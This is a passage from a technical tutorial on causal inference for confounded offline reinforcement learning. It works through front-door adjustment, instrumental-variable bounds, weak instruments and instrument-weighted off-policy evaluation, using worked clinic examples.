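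The reward depends only on the recorded state and action, so confounding affects only the transitions. The second adjustment gives P(s' | s, do(m)) by averaging P(s' | s, a', m) over the recorded actions a'. In the clinic example, if recovery is the next state and has a value of 1, the half-step values are 0.65 and 0.40. The Q-value of prescribing is then 0.625 when the immediate reward is zero.

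The algorithm fits one linear regression for each half of the step and adds a separate exploration bonus to each. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most a constant times (Δ₁ + Δ₂) √(d³ H⁴ K), where Δ₁ and Δ₂, one for each regression, correspond to Δ in the back-door version.

This guarantee relies on a demanding assumption. For the first regression, the learner must know the features' averages over the hidden confounder, both among all cases in a state and among the cases that received each action. In the back-door version, one could estimate these averages from the log because it records the confounder, but here the log doesn't record it. The regret bound requires knowing these averages, even though the identification argument doesn't.

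When no new episodes are possible, a learner has to choose a policy from the log alone and may choose actions whose estimated value is high only because the log contains few examples of them. *Pessimistic Causal Reinforcement Learning with Mediators for Confounded Offline Data* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem together with confounding. Its algorithm, PESCAL, uses the front-door criterion and is pessimistic, meaning that it evaluates policies using cautious, low estimates of their value. A mediator makes it easier to be cautious about rare actions, because a rarely tried action a enters the front-door formula only through P(m | s, a), its effect on the mediator. The formula averages what happens after the mediator over all recorded actions, so the log may contain plenty of information about that part.

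*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) applies the same mediator conditions to safe control. A mediator is one way to obtain an unbiased Q-function from records of a system with hidden variables, if states, actions and mediators are all discrete.

### How wrong the formula can be

Critics have long doubted that real mediators meet the conditions. In Pearl's own example, smoking may cause cancer by routes other than tar, and whatever leads people to smoke may also affect how much tar they accumulate. The next table shows the effect of such failures in the one-visit clinic. Each figure is the difference in recovery between prescribing to everybody and prescribing to nobody.

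| Departure from the conditions | True effect | Raw difference | Front-door formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| The prescription itself adds 0.10 to recovery | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Pharmacy slightly favours severe cases | 0.20 | −0.025 | 0.13 |
| Pharmacy strongly favours severe cases | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

A prescription could help directly if, for example, it prompted a follow-up call. The formula omits this direct effect, so it gives 0.675 as the value of prescribing to everybody, when the true value is 0.725. If the same error of 0.05 occurred at every step of a long process with a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated policy value would be wrong by 0.5.

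Breum and colleagues show that the formula's result can still have a meaning under a different set of assumptions, which allow a direct effect. It is the average outcome if every patient's mediator took the value it would have had under the chosen actions, while the actions themselves stayed as they were. In the clinic, 0.675 would then be the recovery rate if the pharmacy treated everyone as having a prescription and the doctors prescribed as before. This may interest someone who wants to reform the pharmacy, but it is not the value of a prescribing policy.

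Confounding of the mediator can cause larger errors. In the slight case, the pharmacy supplies 95% of severe and 85% of mild patients who have a prescription, and 15% of severe and 5% of mild patients who do not. This reduces the estimated effect by a third. In the strong case, the percentages are 100 and 80 with a prescription and 20 and 0 without one. The front-door estimate then has the wrong sign and is further from the truth than the raw comparison.

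The reason is that the formula relies on the few patients whose drug use differs from their prescription. In the slight case, only 57% of the patients who missed their prescribed drug are severely ill, compared with 80% of all patients with a prescription. The formula treats this difference in severity as part of the drug's effect.

Estimates are noisier and more biased when the action almost determines the mediator. If the pharmacy supplied 99% of patients who had a prescription and 1% of those who did not, 1,000 records would contain about five patients who had a prescription but were not supplied, and about five who were supplied without one. The standard error of the estimated effect would be 0.14, compared with 0.04 for the original pharmacy. If the pharmacy also favored severe cases by one percentage point, the estimate would fall from 0.245 to 0.156. If it supplied every patient with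 a prescription and no one else, both groups would be empty and the formula would be undefined.

Mediators close to the action are more likely to carry its whole effect, but they vary little once the action is known. Breum and colleagues list several applications with such mediators, such as actual enrolment in a job-training programme after signing up for it, or sharing a ride after choosing to. Biological measurements further along the causal path vary more, but they leave more room for direct effects and hidden causes.

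### Which failures the records can reveal

Records of A, M and Y alone can never show that the front-door conditions are false. Any table of the three variables in which every combination occurs could come from a clinic that meets the conditions, where a hidden variable U fully determines the doctor's choice and recovery depends on M and U exactly as it depends on M and A in the table. The same table could also come from a clinic with no hidden cause, where the prescription affects recovery directly. For our first table, the values of prescribing to everybody and to nobody are 0.625 and 0.425 in the front-door clinic, and 0.505 and 0.545 in the other. If we drop all the conditions, we can conclude from the records only that the value of prescribing to everybody lies between about 0.25 and 0.75, since half of the patients had no prescription and we don't know how they would have fared with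 one.

A fourth variable can make a test possible. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, use what they call an anchor. Suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the doctors' screens show a reminder to prescribe. On those days they prescribe to 90% of severe and 30% of mild patients, and on other days to 70% and 10%. The reminder, Z, has no other effect. If the front-door conditions hold, the quantity

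Σ_a P(y | m, a, z) P(a | z)

is the same for both values of z, because it equals the recovery rate after setting M to m, and the reminder cannot affect that. This is a Verma constraint, an equality that the causal model implies but that is not an ordinary conditional independence in the data. Bhattacharya and Nabi show that if such a constraint holds between the anchor and the outcome, it is sufficient to confirm the front-door model. The result needs mild background assumptions, in particular that separate influences do not happen to cancel.

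For patients who receive the drug, the quantity is 0.65 on both reminder days and other days in the original clinic. With the direct effect of 0.10, it is 0.71 on reminder days and 0.69 on other days. With the pharmacy that slightly favours severe cases, it is 0.617 on reminder days and 0.588 on other days. The test can therefore detect both failures, but only with a lot of data. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02, as large as the gap from the direct effect. Other things can also cause a gap, such as a reminder that makes doctors examine patients more carefully.

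Few analysts have a suitable anchor. Those without one would have to assess how much the estimate changes under plausible violations. Breum and colleagues leave methods for doing this with a confounded mediator to future research.

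## What an instrument identifies in a single decision

In the last example, a reminder that appeared on doctors' screens on randomly chosen days made it possible to test the front-door conditions. Such a variable can also identify the effect of a treatment without a mediator or a record of the confounder. The reminder leads doctors to treat more patients. Because the days are chosen at random, patients who come on reminder days are on average no more ill than the others, so if more of them recover, the extra treatments must be the reason.

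### Three conditions

A recorded variable Z is an instrument if it meets three conditions:

- Relevance: Z changes the probability of the action.
- Independence: Z is independent of the hidden confounder.
- Exclusion: Z affects the outcome only through the action.

Sometimes these conditions hold only among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst then does the calculations below within each group and averages the results.

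The most convincing instruments are randomised. For example, a trial can invite a random half of its participants to a screening test and leave them free to decline. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) discusses the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which randomly assigned priority for conscription by date of birth and which economists can use to study how military service affects earnings. *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* (Swanson, Hernán and colleagues, 2018) lists calendar time, geographic variation, providers' preferences and genetic variants as common choices for studies without randomisation.

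We can check in the records whether an instrument is relevant, but independence and exclusion need an argument. People who live near a specialist hospital may be wealthier than others, which would violate independence. They may also reach an emergency room sooner, which would violate exclusion. Exclusion could also fail when the instrument is a doctor's preference for a drug, because doctors who prescribe it often may also order more tests. Randomisation secures independence but not exclusion. In the draft lottery, for example, a man with a low number might have stayed in college to avoid the army and earned more as a result. Exclusion is most credible in a double-blind trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who is in which group.

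### The clinic with a reminder

Suppose severity U is again missing from the first clinic's records. The reminder appears on half of all days (Z = 1), and doctors treat a patient with probability 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.4U. Recovery has probability 0.6 + 0.2A − 0.4U, as before. In 1,000 patients the expected counts are these:

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover | All who recover |
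|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder (500 patients) | 350 | 190 | 150 | 80 | 270 (54%) |
| No reminder (500 patients) | 150 | 70 | 350 | 160 | 230 (46%) |

Overall, 52% of treated and 48% of untreated patients recover, a difference of 0.04 that understates the true effect of 0.20. The reminder, which is the instrument, raises the recovery rate by 0.08 and the treatment rate by 0.40. Dividing the first by the second gives the true effect, 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20. Statisticians call this quotient the Wald ratio.

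To see when the ratio is right, let δ(u) be the amount by which the reminder raises the probability of treatment among patients with U = u, and let γ(u) be the effect of treatment on their recovery. The three conditions, with the usual assumption that U and the recorded characteristics account for all confounding of A and Y, give

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = Σ_u P(u) δ(u) γ(u)

Dividing by the average of δ(U) shows that the Wald ratio equals

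E[γ(U)] + Cov(δ(U), γ(U)) / E[δ(U)]

The first term is the average effect in the population. The second is an error that arises if the reminder changes treatment more often for patients who benefit more, or less, than others. In the clinic, δ is 0.4 and γ is 0.2 at both levels of severity, so the error is zero, but the three conditions do not guarantee this.

### Monotonicity and the effect on compliers

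Imbens and Angrist point out that the ratio can be zero or negative even if treatment helps everybody. Suppose patients see one of two doctors at random, and the doctors' habits serve as the instrument. Doctor B treats more patients than doctor A, but they disagree about whom to treat. Forty per cent of patients would receive treatment only from B, and it would raise their chance of recovery by 0.1. Another 20% would receive it only from A, and it would raise their chance by 0.2. The two doctors' patients then recover at the same rate, since 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.2, and the ratio is zero.

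Monotonicity rules this out by requiring the instrument to push everyone in the same direction, if it pushes them at all. Let A(z) be the treatment a patient would receive if the instrument had the value z. The difference in recovery rates is

P(A(1) = 1, A(0) = 0) × (average effect in these patients) − P(A(1) = 0, A(0) = 1) × (average effect in these patients)

Monotonicity makes the second probability zero. The first probability then equals the difference in treatment rates, so dividing by that difference gives the average effect among patients with A(1) = 1 and A(0) = 0. These patients are the compliers, whose treatment follows the instrument. Imbens and Angrist named their average effect the local average treatment effect.

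They consider monotonicity plausible for the draft lottery, since a man who would serve with one lottery number would presumably also serve with a number that gave him higher priority. They consider it unlikely when two officials screen applicants for a social programme using several criteria, because monotonicity would require the more lenient official to accept everyone the stricter one accepts. The same doubt applies to instruments based on doctors' prescribing habits.

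### Why treating everyone needs more

A policy that treats everyone also treats people whose treatment the instrument never changed. Suppose that the reminder never causes a doctor to withhold treatment, so that monotonicity holds in the clinic. There are then three kinds of patient:

| Patients | Share | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 40% | 60% | 40% |
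| Always-takers, treated with or without a reminder | 30% | 47% | Unknown |
| Never-takers, untreated with or without a reminder | 30% | Unknown | 53% |

The known figures come from subtraction. For example, 38% of patients on reminder days are treated and recover, compared with 14% on other days. The difference of 24 percentage points is the share of all patients who are compliers and recover if treated. Compliers make up 40% of patients, so 24/40, or 60%, of compliers recover if treated.

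The value of treating everyone is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.467 + 0.3θ, where θ is the recovery rate of never-takers if treated. This equals 0.38 + 0.3θ, which can range from 0.38 to 0.68. The true θ is 0.733 and the true value is 0.60, but the records would look the same if no never-taker would recover under treatment. The value of treating nobody can range from 0.32 to 0.62, depending on the recovery rate of always-takers if untreated.

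Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, reviewed 309 applied studies from leading journals in economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Many estimated a complier effect, although few had a specific interest in compliers. Of the studies that estimated it, 61% made claims suggesting that they had estimated something else. The complier effect differs from the population average effect by the share of non-compliers times the difference in effects between compliers and non-compliers. An analyst can estimate the share of non-compliers but not the difference in effects.

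### Bounds without further assumptions

The intervals for the two policies do not depend on monotonicity. For treating everyone, independence, exclusion and consistency give

P(Y(1) = 1)

= P(Y(1) = 1 | Z = 1)

= P(Y = 1, A = 1 | Z = 1) + P(Y(1) = 1, A = 0 | Z = 1)

In the records, the first term is 0.38. The second term concerns untreated patients and lies between 0 and their share, 0.30, so the value is between 0.38 and 0.68. The same argument for days without a reminder gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.84. The value must lie in both intervals, and the first lies inside the second, so the first gives the bounds.

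Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the tightest possible bounds on the average effect in the 1990s. They divided patients into sixteen types by how their treatment responds to the instrument and how their outcome responds to treatment, then used linear programming to find the smallest and largest average effect compatible with the records. *IV-ICL* (2026) summarises their solution as the largest of eight lower limits and the smallest of eight upper limits. Four of the limits on each side follow from simple intervals, like those above, for treating everyone and treating no one. Swanson and colleagues show that the other four narrow the result only when the records contain evidence that the instrument pushes some people away from treatment. Assuming monotonicity therefore doesn't narrow the bounds on the population effect, although it identifies the complier effect.

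Richardson and Robins (2024), in *Assumptions and Bounds in the Instrumental Variable Model*, prove the bounds under weaker assumptions and for instruments with any number of values. They also show that the values of treating everyone and treating no one can vary independently within their intervals. In the clinic, the effect of treatment can therefore be anything from 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24 to 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. A policy that treats each patient with probability p has a value between 0.32 + 0.06p and 0.62 + 0.06p. This interval has width 0.30, compared with 0.50 if the reminder were not in the records. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that computing bounds within groups of patients with similar recorded characteristics, then averaging them, can give substantially narrower bounds.

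The endpoints often describe absurd situations, which an analyst may be able to exclude. Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, calculate how extreme the unknown recovery rates would have to be to reverse a decision. One of their examples is a trial that invited women with very dense breast tissue to an extra MRI scan. About 59% of the invited women accepted, and nobody in the control group had the scan. Among compliers, the scan lowered breast cancer incidence by 0.42 percentage points. For all women, the bounds run from a reduction of 0.45 points to an increase of 40 points, but the upper end would require every woman who declined the scan to develop cancer if she had it. The scan would increase incidence overall only if it more than doubled these women's risk. If it multiplied their risk by at most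 1.2, it would reduce incidence overall by 0.21 to 0.45 points.

In their other example, a lottery offered access to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Insurance raised the share of compliers who visited a primary care doctor by 19 percentage points, but the bounds on the average effect for all participants run from −29 to 42 points. Locher and colleagues narrow these bounds to between 14 and 22 points by assuming that never-takers and always-takers would differ from compliers under the unobserved condition by no more than they do under the observed one. In the clinic, if we assume that treatment doesn't harm always-takers, its average effect is positive unless it would cut the recovery rate of never-takers to less than half.

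### No interaction with the hidden variable

The Wald ratio equals the population average effect under a stronger assumption, that either δ or γ is the same at every level of the hidden variable. Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) prove this in *Bounded, efficient and multiply robust estimation of average treatment effects*, without assuming monotonicity. The result follows from the formula above, because the covariance is zero when either quantity is constant.

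Either version also gives the value of a policy. If γ is constant, treatment adds the same amount for everyone, and the recovery rate on reminder days is the value of treating no one plus 0.20 for each treated patient. Subtracting 0.7 × 0.20 from 0.54 leaves 0.40, and adding 0.20 gives 0.60 for treating everyone. If δ is constant instead, the expected outcome under action a is

E[Y(a)] = [P(Y = 1, A = a | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1, A = a | Z = 0)] / [P(A = a | Z = 1) − P(A = a | Z = 0)]

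The formula gives (0.38 − 0.14) / 0.4 = 0.60 for treatment and (0.16 − 0.32) / (−0.4) = 0.40 for no treatment. These are the compliers' recovery rates. A constant δ means compliers have the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole clinic, so they can represent it. *Identification and Debiased Learning of Causal Effects with General Instrumental Variables* (Chen, Zhang and Cui, 2025) extends the formula to more than two actions and to instruments with many values.

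Neither version is easy to defend. If doctors already treated 90% of severe cases without a reminder, a reminder could not add another 40 percentage points, and δ would have to vary with severity. γ is certain to be constant if treatment affects nobody, but otherwise its constancy depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. In the clinic, treatment adds 0.20 to every patient's chance of recovery, which doubles it for severe cases but raises it by only a third for mild ones. Swanson and colleagues note that assuming constant differences leads to a different formula from assuming constant ratios, and that both can hold only if treatment has no effect. Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend recording as many causes of the action and outcome as possible, even with a randomised instrument, because the assumption then only needs to hold among similar patients.

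### Finding the best rule without its value

Choosing between actions requires less information than computing a policy's value. If a policy can use recorded characteristics L, the best rule treats a patient when the average effect among patients with the same L is positive, so only the sign of that effect needs to be known.

Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity*, assume only that δ(U) and γ(U) are uncorrelated within each group L. The Wald ratio for each group is then the average effect in that group, and the optimal rule treats the groups with positive ratios. The value of this rule is still unknown. If we subtract the effect times the treatment rate from the recovery rate, as before, the remainder is the value of treating no one plus the covariance between γ(U) and the probability of treatment.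 This covariance is positive when doctors tend to pick the patients who benefit most, but the analyst can't estimate its size from the records. The analyst therefore knows the difference in value between any two rules, but not the value of either or whether the better one would improve on current practice.

The Wald ratio can have the correct sign even when its size is wrong. In the earlier variant of the clinic, treatment raises recovery by 0.30 in severe cases and lowers it by 0.10 in mild ones, for an average effect of 0.10. If the reminder raises the treatment rate by 0.6 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones, the ratio is 0.20. This is twice the true average effect, but an analyst who relied on it would still choose to treat everyone, which is the best policy for a clinic that can't observe severity. The formula for a constant δ would put the value of treating no one at 0.30 instead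 of 0.40. If the reminder instead raised the treatment rate by 0.1 for severe cases and 0.7 for mild ones, the ratio would be −0.05 and the analyst would wrongly choose to treat no one.

Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes*, show that the ratio has the right sign exactly when

E[ (γ(U) / E[γ(U)]) × (δ(U) / E[δ(U)]) ] > 0

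within each group L. In the two cases just described, the left side is 2 and −0.5. The condition holds, for instance, if treatment helps on average and people who expect to benefit respond more strongly to encouragement. Bounds that exclude zero also settle the sign, without this condition.

An analyst can find the best treatment rule for compliers without knowing who was treated. In a trial with monotonicity, an invitation to treatment can improve a group's average outcome only if treatment helps the group's compliers. The best rule for compliers is therefore to treat the groups in which invited patients did better than those not invited.

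Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen learned each rule from 500 patients in their 2019 simulations. With a hidden confounder and linear rules, the two instrumental methods achieved average outcomes of 0.92, close to the best possible 1.00, while two methods that assume no hidden confounding achieved 0.36 and 0.38. Without hidden confounding, all four scored between 0.96 and 0.97. The simulated treatment effects did not depend on the hidden confounder, so the identifying assumption was true by construction. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen also applied the methods to census data to decide whether mothers who want to stay in work should have a third child, using the sexes of the first two children as the instrument. The differences between methods were small there compared with the variation between samples.

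### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the action. The Wald ratio then has a denominator close to zero, so small errors in the numerator cause large errors in the result. With 1,000 records, the standard error in the clinic example is about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for a trial that randomly assigned half of the patients to treatment. If the reminder raised the treatment rate by 0.04 instead of 0.40, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.80, and the analyst would need 100,000 records to bring it back to 0.08. The formula is also unreliable for weak instruments, because the ratio no longer has an approximately normal distribution.

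A weak instrument also increases the bias from small violations of the conditions, and more records don't reduce that bias. Suppose the reminder makes doctors examine patients a little more carefully, which raises recovery by 0.01 directly. The bias is 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025 with the original reminder and 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25 with the weak one, which is larger than the effect of treatment.

In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) replicated 67 articles from three leading journals and found signs of both problems. Researchers often overestimated the strength of their instruments, for example by treating related observations as independent, and the usual tests frequently understated the uncertainty. Most instrumental estimates were considerably larger than ordinary regression estimates. The gap was larger for weaker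 instruments in observational studies, but not in experiments. Lal and colleagues think independence or exclusion may have failed in the observational studies, which would fit the weak reminder calculation.

### Inequalities that can refute an instrument

An invalid instrument sometimes leaves evidence in the records. Pearl (2013; first published in 1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, derived inequalities that a valid instrument must satisfy. With two values for each variable, they are

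P(Y = y, A = a | Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 − y, A = a | Z = 0) ≤ 1

for each action a and outcome y. They follow from the bounds. Suppose that on reminder days 80% of all patients are treated and recover, and on other days 30% are treated and do not recover. According to the first figure, treating everyone would cure at least 80% of patients, but according to the second it would cure at most 70%. Both cannot be true, so independence or exclusion must be false.

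Passing this test is weak evidence that the instrument is valid. Swanson and colleagues cite a proof that any records satisfying the inequalities could have come from a valid instrument. In the clinic, the four sums are 0.54, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.46, far below 1. If the reminder also directly raised every patient's chance of recovery by 0.20, the instrument would still pass, with a largest sum of 0.68, but the Wald ratio would be 0.70 instead of 0.20.

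Monotonicity adds stricter requirements. For example, the share of patients who both receive treatment and recover must be at least as high on reminder days as on other days. The clinic with the direct effect of 0.20 passes these tests too.

Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the no-interaction assumptions have no testable consequences when the instrument has two values. An instrument with more values allows a partial check. If the clinic used no reminder, a message on the screen or a phone call, and each reminder raised the treatment rate by an amount that didn't vary with severity, then comparing the message with no reminder would give the same value for treating everyone as comparing the phone call with no reminder. Chen and colleagues propose such comparisons. A clear disagreement between the two values refutes the assumption.

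## Instruments in repeated decisions

When a clinic sees each patient more than once, recovery reflects several treatments, and one random encouragement at the start gives only one comparison. Suppose the clinic sees each patient twice and tosses a coin at the first visit to decide whether reminders to treat will appear at both visits. The reminders raise the treatment rate by 0.4 at the first visit and by 0.2 at the second, and they raise the recovery rate by 0.08. If the first treatment adds β₁ to every patient's chance of recovery and the second adds β₂, then

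0.4β₁ + 0.2β₂ = 0.08

This equation has many solutions. The difference between the two groups fits both β₁ = 0.20 with β₂ = 0 and β₁ = 0 with β₂ = 0.40. Always treating is better than never treating by 0.20 in the first case and by 0.40 in the second.

### What one instrument can identify

A structural model supplies the missing information by assumption. If both treatments add the same amount β, then 0.6β = 0.08, so β is 0.13 and always treating adds 0.27. James Robins generalised this calculation in 1994 with structural nested mean models. The analyst subtracts from each patient's outcome the effect that the model attributes to the treatments received, then finds the parameters that give the remainder the same average in both instrument groups. An instrument with two values provides one equation and can fix only one parameter, so the analyst cannot use it to test whether the two treatments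 have equal effects. Further equations can come from an instrument with more values, or from a recorded characteristic that changes the instrument's strength but not the treatment effects.

Analysing the second visit separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the patients have a lasting, unrecorded frailty U, and doctors treat with probability 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.4U at the first visit, where Z is 1 if the coin toss assigned a reminder and 0 otherwise. Among patients who receive this first treatment, 64% are frail if they had a reminder and 83% if they did not, because without a reminder doctors rarely treat patients who aren't frail. The coin toss is independent of frailty among all patients but not within this treated group, so it cannot serve as an instrument for the group's second treatment. A new coin toss at the second visit would be independent of frailty in every group.

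Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable*, therefore say that an instrument that changes over time is essential when there are several stages. Daily rainfall could be one, but a genetic trait such as sickle cell could not. A permanent instrument can still work at every step if it keeps changing the decisions, confounding is memoryless, and the current state contains everything relevant from the past. The last two conditions keep the instrument independent of the hidden variable within each state. The theorems for long processes do not cover this case, because they require each new instrument value to be independent of the past given the current state.

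### Weights that reproduce the target policy

*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the policy value in a confounded Markov decision process with two actions and a separate binary instrument Z_t at each step. Relevance, independence and exclusion must hold within each state, and exclusion must apply to both the reward and the next state. Confounding must be memoryless, and the effect of the action must not vary with the hidden variable.

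Consider one step in state s. Let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the treatment rates with and without a reminder, m(s) the expected reward without treatment, and τ(s) the effect of treatment. In the records,

E[R | s, Z = z] = m(s) + p_z(s) τ(s)

Under the target policy, the expected reward is m(s) + π(1 | s) τ(s). To get this from the two recorded averages, we need weights that satisfy two requirements:

c(1 | s) + c(0 | s) = 1

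c(1 | s) p₁(s) + c(0 | s) p₀(s) = π(1 | s)

The first requirement leaves m(s) unchanged, and the second replaces the recorded treatment rates with the target policy's. The solution is

c(1 | s) = [π(1 | s) − p₀(s)] / [p₁(s) − p₀(s)]

c(0 | s) = [p₁(s) − π(1 | s)] / [p₁(s) − p₀(s)]

In the one-visit clinic with a reminder, the treatment rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and the recovery rates are 0.54 and 0.46. For treating everyone, the weights are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and −0.3/0.4 = −0.75, so the value is 1.75 × 0.54 − 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.60. For treating no one, the weights are swapped and the value is 0.40. The calculation extends the straight line through two points, a recovery rate of 0.46 at a treatment rate of 0.3 and 0.54 at 0.7, to treatment rates of 1 and 0.

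For a whole process, the theorem is

V(π) = Σ_t γ^(t−1) Σ r_t P(s_1) Π_{k≤t} c(z_k | s_k) P(a_k | s_k, z_k) P(r_k, s_{k+1} | s_k, z_k, a_k)

where the inner sum runs over all histories of states, instrument values, actions and rewards. The proof uses the Markov property to split the process into single steps and then applies the weights at each one. Summing over a_k leaves P(r_k, s_{k+1} | s_k, z_k), so the formula compares visits with and without a reminder and never compares treated with untreated patients.

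Suppose the clinic tosses a new coin, Z_t, at each of two visits, and severity, U_t, is unrecorded and drawn anew at each visit. Doctors treat with probability 0.1 + 0.4Z_t + 0.4U_t. The recorded state at the second visit, S2, indicates whether the patient has a fever, and the probability of fever is 0.5 − 0.2A1 + 0.2U1. The probability of recovery is 0.6 + 0.2A2 − 0.4U2 − 0.2S2. The true values are 0.52 for always treating and 0.28 for never treating.

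In the records, 46% of patients have a fever after a first visit with a reminder and 54% after one without, so the weights give a fever rate of 1.75 × 0.46 − 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.40 if the clinic treats everyone. At the second visit, the same weights give recovery rates of 0.60 without a fever and 0.40 with one. The value of always treating is therefore 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52, which matches the true value. The ordinary g-formula, which does not adjust for the hidden severity, gives 0.43 for always treating and 0.37 for never treating, a difference of about a quarter of the true advantage.

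### Negative weights and small denominators

The weights serve as probabilities for the instrument, but they lie between 0 and 1 only if the target policy's treatment rate lies between the two recorded rates. A policy that treats half of the clinic's patients has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A policy with a treatment rate outside the recorded range has one negative weight, and evaluating it requires extending the line beyond the data.

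This can produce impossible estimates. If a fever followed 10% of visits with a reminder and 30% of visits without one, the estimated probability of a fever under always treating would be −0.05. With unlimited data, such a result would refute the assumptions. In a small sample it may only be noise, but it can still prevent the repeated updates that solve the Bellman equation from converging.

The denominator p₁(s) − p₀(s) has to be large enough in every state that matters. If reminders changed the treatment rate from 0.48 to 0.52, the weights for treating everyone would be 13 and −12, and an error of 0.01 in one recovery rate would change the estimated value by about 0.12. Multiplying weights over many steps makes the estimate more sensitive to such errors. With the original reminder, dividing c by the instrument's probability of one half gives each record a weight of 3.5 or −1.5, with an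 average square of 7.25. Over ten visits, the average squared product is about 400 million, compared with 2.6 million for always treating in the clinic that recorded severity.

### When the average next state is not enough

Xu and colleagues' no-interaction assumption is that the action's effects on the expected reward and the expected next state do not vary with the hidden variable. But their proof uses a stronger condition, that the action's effect on the probability of each next state does not vary with the hidden variable.

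An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the next state is a severity score of 0, 1 or 2. Without an operation, every patient's score is 1. An operation leaves mild cases at 1 and moves severe cases to 0 or 2 with equal chance. The average score is 1 for both kinds of patient with or without the operation, so the assumption about averages holds. If the chance of later recovery is 1 at a score of 0, 0.8 at 1, and zero at 2, operating on no one has a value of 0.80. Operating on everyone has a value of 0.65, because severe cases then recover only half the time.

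With the clinic's reminder and doctors, the weights give 0.62 and 0.77. The difference between the policies is right, but both values are too low by 0.03. Results can be much worse if the reminder affects mild and severe cases differently. Suppose doctors operate on half of the severe cases with or without a reminder, and a reminder raises the operation rate for mild cases from 10% to 90%. The overall operation rates are still 0.3 and 0.7, but the recovery rate is the same whether or not there is a reminder. The formula then gives both policies a value of 0.725, so the operation appears to do no harm when it actually does.

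The following condition is sufficient for the next state. For every possible s',

P(s' | s, do(1), u) − P(s' | s, do(0), u)

must be the same for all u. The effect of the action on the average of any function of the next state then does not depend on u, and this includes the value function, which the analyst does not know in advance. The reward still needs only the condition on its average. A condition on the average next state is enough if the state has just two values, like the fever, or if the value function is linear. Value functions are often non-linear, for instance when a policy changes its action at a threshold.

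### Estimators and their tests

Xu and colleagues' direct estimator uses a Q-function that depends on the instrument as well as the state and action. The instrument has no direct effect on the reward, but together with the action it carries information about the hidden variable. In the one-visit clinic, 54% of treated patients recover if there was a reminder and 47% if there was not. The value function is

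V(s) = Σ_z,a c(z | s) P(a | s, z) Q(s, z, a)

The analyst finds Q and V by repeated regression, as in the front-door method. A second estimator averages the recorded rewards with weights ω(S) c(Z | S) / P(Z | S) and divides the result by 1 − γ. Here ω is the discounted state ratio used when the causes are fully recorded.

The combined estimator adds a correction to the direct one, namely the average over all recorded steps of

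ω(S) [c(Z | S) / P(Z | S)] { Y − E[Y | S, Z] − (A − P(A = 1 | S, Z)) Δ(S) } / (1 − γ)

Here Y is R + γV(S') and Δ(S) is the Wald ratio for Y in state S. The first difference corrects errors in the predicted outcomes, and the second accounts for errors in the estimated treatment rates, which also enter the weights c. The estimate is consistent if the model of the action is right and either the Q-function is right or the instrument's probabilities and the state ratio are both right. If all the models converge fast enough, the estimate reaches the efficiency bound and is asymptotically normal, which gives a confidence interval.

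In a small simulation with histories of 100 steps, Xu and colleagues deliberately shifted some of the models away from the truth. The estimator was seriously biased only when they shifted both groups of models. The simulation slightly violates the no-interaction assumption because, when the state is 0, the action raises the probability of a reward by 0.15 at one value of the hidden variable and by 0.23 at the other. The resulting error is small because the instrument's effect on the action varies only between 0.38 and 0.44.

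A second simulation used 1,000 histories and compared the instrumental estimator with three standard estimators that assume no hidden confounding. The instrumental estimator had the smallest bias and mean squared error at every sample size, while the errors of the others hardly fell as the number of histories grew. Xu and colleagues had included the instrument in the state for the standard estimators, but this did not remove their bias. In this simulation, the action and the hidden variable each shift the next state by a fixed amount, so the condition on averages holds but the one on probabilities does not. Failing the second condition does no harm if the value function is close to linear.

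### The short-video advertising study

In the application, a short-video company that advertises its apps decided at random whether to bid for each advertising slot. The instrument is the bid, the action is showing the advertisement, and the reward is a download. Rival companies' bids are the hidden variable, since they affect both who wins the slot and what the customer sees if the company loses.

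Randomisation makes the bids independent of the rivals, and bidding clearly makes the advertisement more likely to appear. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a bid can influence customers only through what they see. The no-interaction assumption is harder to accept, because the company's advertisement replaces another one, so its effect probably depends on which rival would otherwise have won.

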